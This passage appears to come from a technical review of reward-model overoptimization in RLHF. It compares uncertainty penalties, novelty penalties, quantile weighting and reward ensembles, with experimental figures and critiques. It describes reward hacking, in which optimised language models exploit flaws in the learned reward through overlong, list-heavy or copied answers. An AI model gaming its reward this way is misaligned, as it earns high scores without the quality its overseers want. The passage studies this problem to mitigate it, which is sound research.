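| Comparison | Dialogue (200 prompts) | Summaries (100 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each answer against PPO | 33.5–27.0 | 50–30 |
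| AdvPO against PPO | 31.0–20.0 | 75–18 |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference answers | 35.5–25.0 | 55–39 |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5–30.5 | 74–17 |

AdvPO's large lead on summaries seems to depend heavily on the reference answers. AdvPO beat PPO by 57 points, and it beat its own version without reference answers by the same margin. Its lead over PPO with reference answers was only 16 points, which is within the sampling error for 100 prompts. The researchers also chose checkpoints differently for the two methods. For PPO they took the one with the highest learned reward, which is where overoptimization does most harm, while for AdvPO they also required that uncertainty had stopped rising. Stopping PPO by the same rule might have reduced AdvPO's lead.

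InfoRM, a reward model from 2024, uses distance in a different feature space. It compresses each answer into a small set of features that keep mainly what predicts preference, and overoptimised answers tend to be outliers in this space. A later version adds a penalty for these outliers, much like the penalty on the logarithm of a Gaussian density described earlier. Compression makes outliers easier to detect in the features it keeps, but an optimiser can change anything the compression discards without being penalised.

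### Caution in best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n is a form of rejection sampling that keeps only the answer the reward model scores highest. It makes overoptimization easy to measure, since raising n increases the pressure on the reward model without further training. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, drew 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. They used a reward model with 70 million parameters to select an answer and a gold model with 7 billion parameters to score the selection. With the plain reward model, the gold score eventually fell as n grew.

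One remedy for overoptimization puts a Gaussian distribution on the small set of weights adjusted during finetuning, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting standard deviation or variance of the reward from the reward itself. Both penalties reduced overoptimization, and the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better. The method approximates the network as a linear function of those weights, so its uncertainty is that of a linear model, and the score is not guaranteed to return to a default away from the training data.

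*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another Bayesian reward model, with up to 405 answers per prompt. Of the three methods compared, ordinary Bradley–Terry training led to selected answers with the highest learned scores but the lowest scores from the gold model.

Another approach measures novelty by prediction error. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network P to reproduce the features T that a frozen reward model computes at one of its layers. The training answers come from the language model itself, so P should be accurate on typical answers and inaccurate on unusual ones. The cautious score is

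r(x, y) − λ |P(x, y) − T(x, y)|²

The idea reverses a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for visiting states where its predictions are poor, and penalises those visits instead. Computing the penalty takes about as much work as computing the reward.

They tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with up to 512 answers per question. A choice counted as right if its final answer was correct. They trained P only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). Each cell gives the best accuracy at any number of answers, then the accuracy at 512.

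| Questions | Reward only | Novelty penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

At 512 answers, the penalty raised accuracy on GSM8K by 9.6 percentage points. This is the clearest measured benefit of penalising unfamiliar answers on language tasks, and it carried over to questions unlike those P was trained on. Yu and colleagues report a relative gain of 15.5%, which compares the best accuracy with the penalty to the final accuracy without it.

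On the two harder sets, however, ignoring the reward worked best. That method picks the most typical answer, which helps when typical answers are right more often than the ones a misleading reward model scores highest. Formatting may explain part of the penalty's benefit. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, while the cautious score ranked it 996th. Yu and colleagues think the penalty was large because the answer did not follow the required format.

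Their theory explains why prediction error can act as a distance. Suppose typical answers lie in a flat subspace V of feature space, the learned reward is correct on V, and both P and T are linear. Training fits P to T on V and leaves P random elsewhere, so the prediction error is roughly proportional to the distance from V. The error is zero everywhere in V, even a thousand times further out than any training answer. This is harmless in the theory because the learned reward is correct throughout V, but a real reward model could also be wrong far out in V.

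The theory also describes a milder problem than the experiments show. If the false part of the learned reward varies as much as the true part, best-of-n gets 71% of the best achievable true reward on average. The true reward it gets also keeps growing with n, whereas accuracy on GSM8K fell.

Making P more accurate made the method worse. Larger versions of P reproduced the features with about half the error of the smaller ones, but final accuracy was 78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the smaller ones. A good predictor is also accurate on unusual answers, so its error no longer identifies them. Replacing the reward model's features with those of a random network also weakened the penalty, and final accuracy was at most 74.9%.

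The penalty has no guaranteed minimum far from the data. Choosing among 512 of the model's own answers is a weak search, and a stronger one could look for high-reward answers that P happens to predict well.

### Weighting rewards by their uncertainty

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty to scale the training signal. The reward model predicts several quantiles of an answer's rating, such as the values the rating should exceed 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, and the median serves as the reward. A held-out set of rated answers determines how many neighbouring quantile ranges an interval must include to contain the true rating 90% of the time.

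The width of this interval becomes a noise variance vᵢ for each answer. Like Xu and colleagues' algorithm, the method compares a group of answers to the same prompt. It gives each answer the advantage

Aᵢ = S/(S + vᵢ) × (rᵢ − μ)/√S

where μ is the group's average reward and S is the variance of the group's rewards minus the average noise variance. An answer with a very wide interval has an advantage near zero.

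This weighting is closer to treating uncertain answers as ties than to pessimism, because it weakens both the push towards an uncertain answer with a high reward and the push away from one with a low reward. It also leaves misjudged rewards in the average, μ, which can make a good answer look bad. In the paper's example, four answers have an average reward of 9. A concise, helpful one scores 8, and a wordy one that the reward model misjudges scores 20. The weight can remove the wordy answer's advantage, but the helpful answer remains below average, so training still makes it less likely. Without the wordy answer, the average would be 5.3, and the helpful one would be well above it.

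Pan and colleagues mention less reward hacking in their abstract, but their experiments only test predictions on existing ratings. They ranked test answers by uncertainty and measured the error on the more certain half. On HelpSteer, a dataset of helpfulness ratings, the mean squared error was 0.387, compared with 0.396 for the best of the other methods and 0.611 for a random half. On UltraFeedback, the corresponding figures were 0.383, 0.403 and 1.481.

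The intervals are reliable only for answers that resemble the held-out set. The proof assumes that new and held-out answers come from the same distribution, but an optimiser changes the distribution of new answers. Nothing in the training makes the intervals widen as answers get further from the held-out set, so even a very different answer may have a narrow interval. Pan and colleagues leave severe distribution shifts and tests in reinforcement learning to future work.

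### Errors that a whole ensemble shares

A reward ensemble is a set of reward models that developers train on the same data with different random seeds. Where the models disagree, the data have not settled the reward. Hahami and colleagues show that several common ways of combining the scores come from one formula:

−β log(average of exp(−r/β))

The formula gives the mean score when β is very large and the lowest score when β is very small. Keeping only the first two terms of its expansion gives the variance penalty described earlier. If three models score an answer 5, 5 and −1, the mean is 3, the formula with β = 1 gives 0.09, and the lowest score is −1. If all three models score it 5, all of these values are 5. An ensemble therefore doesn't protect against an error that all its members make.

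Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and finetuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On familiar data, the 25 models' accuracies typically differed by about a percentage point or less. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, they ranked different ones first more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more often, but they also gave each other's top answers scores that were too high.

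Ensembles of five reward models improved the results. In best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries with the largest reward models, the summary chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of comparisons with the initial language model's summary. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. The comparisons were scored by a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so these numbers may be too favourable. Evaluation with a separate language model showed more overoptimization after reinforcement learning.

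Some errors remained even with separate pretraining. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about 50% of answers were written as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All members of an ensemble generally rewarded these changes.

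Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles underestimate uncertainty far from the data because their members extrapolate in the same way. Suppose five reward models have learned to add between 0.009 and 0.011 points per extra character, in equal steps. For a summary 1,000 characters longer than usual, the average bonus is 10 points and the standard deviation is 0.7, so subtracting one standard deviation leaves 9.3. The average and the standard deviation both grow in proportion to the extra length, so the score keeps rising unless more than 14 standard deviations are subtracted. A distance-aware head could do better if its features represent length, because its reward for a summary far longer than any in the data would return to the default.

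Distance from the training data would not help in the same way with the lists. The helpfulness reward models learned from roughly 22,000 pairs of answers, so about 3,500 of the 44,000 answers were probably lists. A new list has many close neighbours in the data, so a distance-aware head would assign its score low uncertainty. The language model changed how often it wrote lists, and a score computed from one answer at a time cannot reflect that change. AdvPO's penalty on the average feature vector could reflect it if the features distinguish lists from other answers.

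Distance from the training data can catch a shared error only if exploiting the error requires unusual inputs. If the optimiser can exploit it by producing ordinary inputs unusually often, the reward model has learned something wrong about familiar inputs, and better labels are a more direct remedy.

### A claimed paradox of conservative training

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, claim that staying close to familiar behaviour can make overoptimisation worse. They finetuned Qwen3-14B with direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They tested values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38 for β, which controls how strongly this training holds the model to its starting point.

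Sahoo and colleagues then trained each version further on GSM8K questions, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward. The reward models were trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. To measure how much more the learned reward grew than the true accuracy, they divided each by its starting value, subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and added up the positive differences. The total was 31.1 for the lowest β, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the highest.

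The most conservative version's answers were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data, with an average cosine distance from its centre of 0.163, compared with 0.175 for the least conservative version. Yet the reward models' scores for these answers differed more from one another, with a standard deviation of 2.09 instead of 1.80. If this holds generally, closeness to the training data does not make a learned reward trustworthy.

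The evidence is too weak to establish that. Three values can be ordered in six ways, so this order would occur by chance a sixth of the time. The value of β also set the strength of a penalty in the second stage of training, so the three runs differed in two ways.

The measure of damage is a bigger problem. For the lowest β, the difference fell to about −3 million. The formula gives such a number if no answers were correct in the first evaluation and about 36% were correct in a later one, because it then divides by a constant of about 0.0000001, included to prevent division by zero. If so, the negative value reflects a real improvement in accuracy, which the total ignores because it counts only positive differences. The low damage score may therefore reflect the starting value more than the extent of overoptimization.

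The proposed mechanism does not fit the data either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β makes the language model's outputs less varied, but they prove the opposite in their appendix for the formula they use. The measured variety was also almost the same in all three versions.

Distance from the centre is also a poor measure of familiarity, because the centre of a varied dataset can be far from every example, like the midpoint between two clusters. The comparison here was also between solutions to mathematics problems and general conversation. Distance to the nearest training answers might have ranked the versions differently.

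Errors also occur near the data, although this experiment does not demonstrate them. One example was the straight-line model that predicted its highest reward exactly where the true reward dropped to zero. Another was an answer that gave ten times the right dose. A penalty on distance from the data does not correct such errors, and may make them more likely to decide the outcome because it removes competing errors far from the data.

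### What caution costs

An optimiser that pursues a cautious score also misses unfamiliar answers that are better than anything in the data. For example, network A's three data points have true rewards of 0, 5 and 8 at x = 0, 1 and 2. A Gaussian process with a default of 0, a length scale of 1 and a prior standard deviation of 3 predicts 4.5 at x = 3, with a standard deviation of 2.2. Subtracting one standard deviation gives a cautious score of 2.4 at x = 3, and the cautious score is highest at exactly x = 2. The true reward at x = 3 is 9, so the optimiser gets one point less than it could have. Near x = 10, where the true reward is −40, the same caution prevents a much larger loss.

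Zhang and colleagues' Gaussian process had this problem in practice. On summaries, its uncertainty rose steeply between steps 100 and 500 of training, while the learned reward and the gold reward still agreed. A penalty based on it would have held back real improvements, so they preferred the simpler penalty, which stayed low during those steps. The Gaussian process used only 2,000 training examples, so it may have treated some answers as unfamiliar even though they resembled the rest of the dataset. More examples, or inducing points that cover the data better, might have prevented the early rise in uncertainty.

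Zhang and colleagues found no way to calculate the right penalty strength, b, in advance. If b is small, the true reward may lie outside the region they guard against, and if it is large, the language model learns too little. They tried four settings and chose one by watching uncertainty and reward during training.

In Yu and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, the best mixture of reward and novelty penalty gave the penalty 80% of the weight and was 81.0% accurate when choosing from 512 answers. Dropping the reward lowered accuracy to 79.8%. The drop is small because a typical answer to a school mathematics problem is usually right. It would probably be larger on tasks where the best answers are rare, such as finding a new proof or an unusual design, but they did not test any tasks of this kind.

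Eisenstein and colleagues found little benefit in combining an ensemble's scores more cautiously. Taking the mean usually worked as well as any other rule, or nearly as well, and taking the lowest score was generally worse. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean helped only with the smaller reward models on summarisation, and only slightly.

New labels can recover the reward lost to caution. In the example, measuring the reward at x = 3 moves the cautious maximum from x = 2 to x = 3, which is the true peak. But a developer using the cautious score to decide what to measure would not choose x = 3, because it scores far below x = 2. A rule that adds two standard deviations ranks x = 3 higher, at 8.9 compared with 8.0 for x = 2. A developer therefore needs one score for choosing what to use and another for choosing what to label.

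*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, 2020) applies the second idea to robots. The reward is a Gaussian process learned from people's comparisons of robot movements, and the algorithm chooses which comparisons to request. In simulations and a user study, it learned flexible reward functions from few answers. Xu and colleagues do the same for language models by sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge.

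Labels gathered this way also change where the reward model is reliable. Each round of labelling adds the language model's current answers to the training data, so a distance penalty no longer discourages improvements that the labels confirm. The cost depends on how many new answers need a label. If a distance-aware uncertainty estimate raises false alarms, as the Gaussian process did on summaries, part of the labelling budget would go to answers whose rewards were already right.
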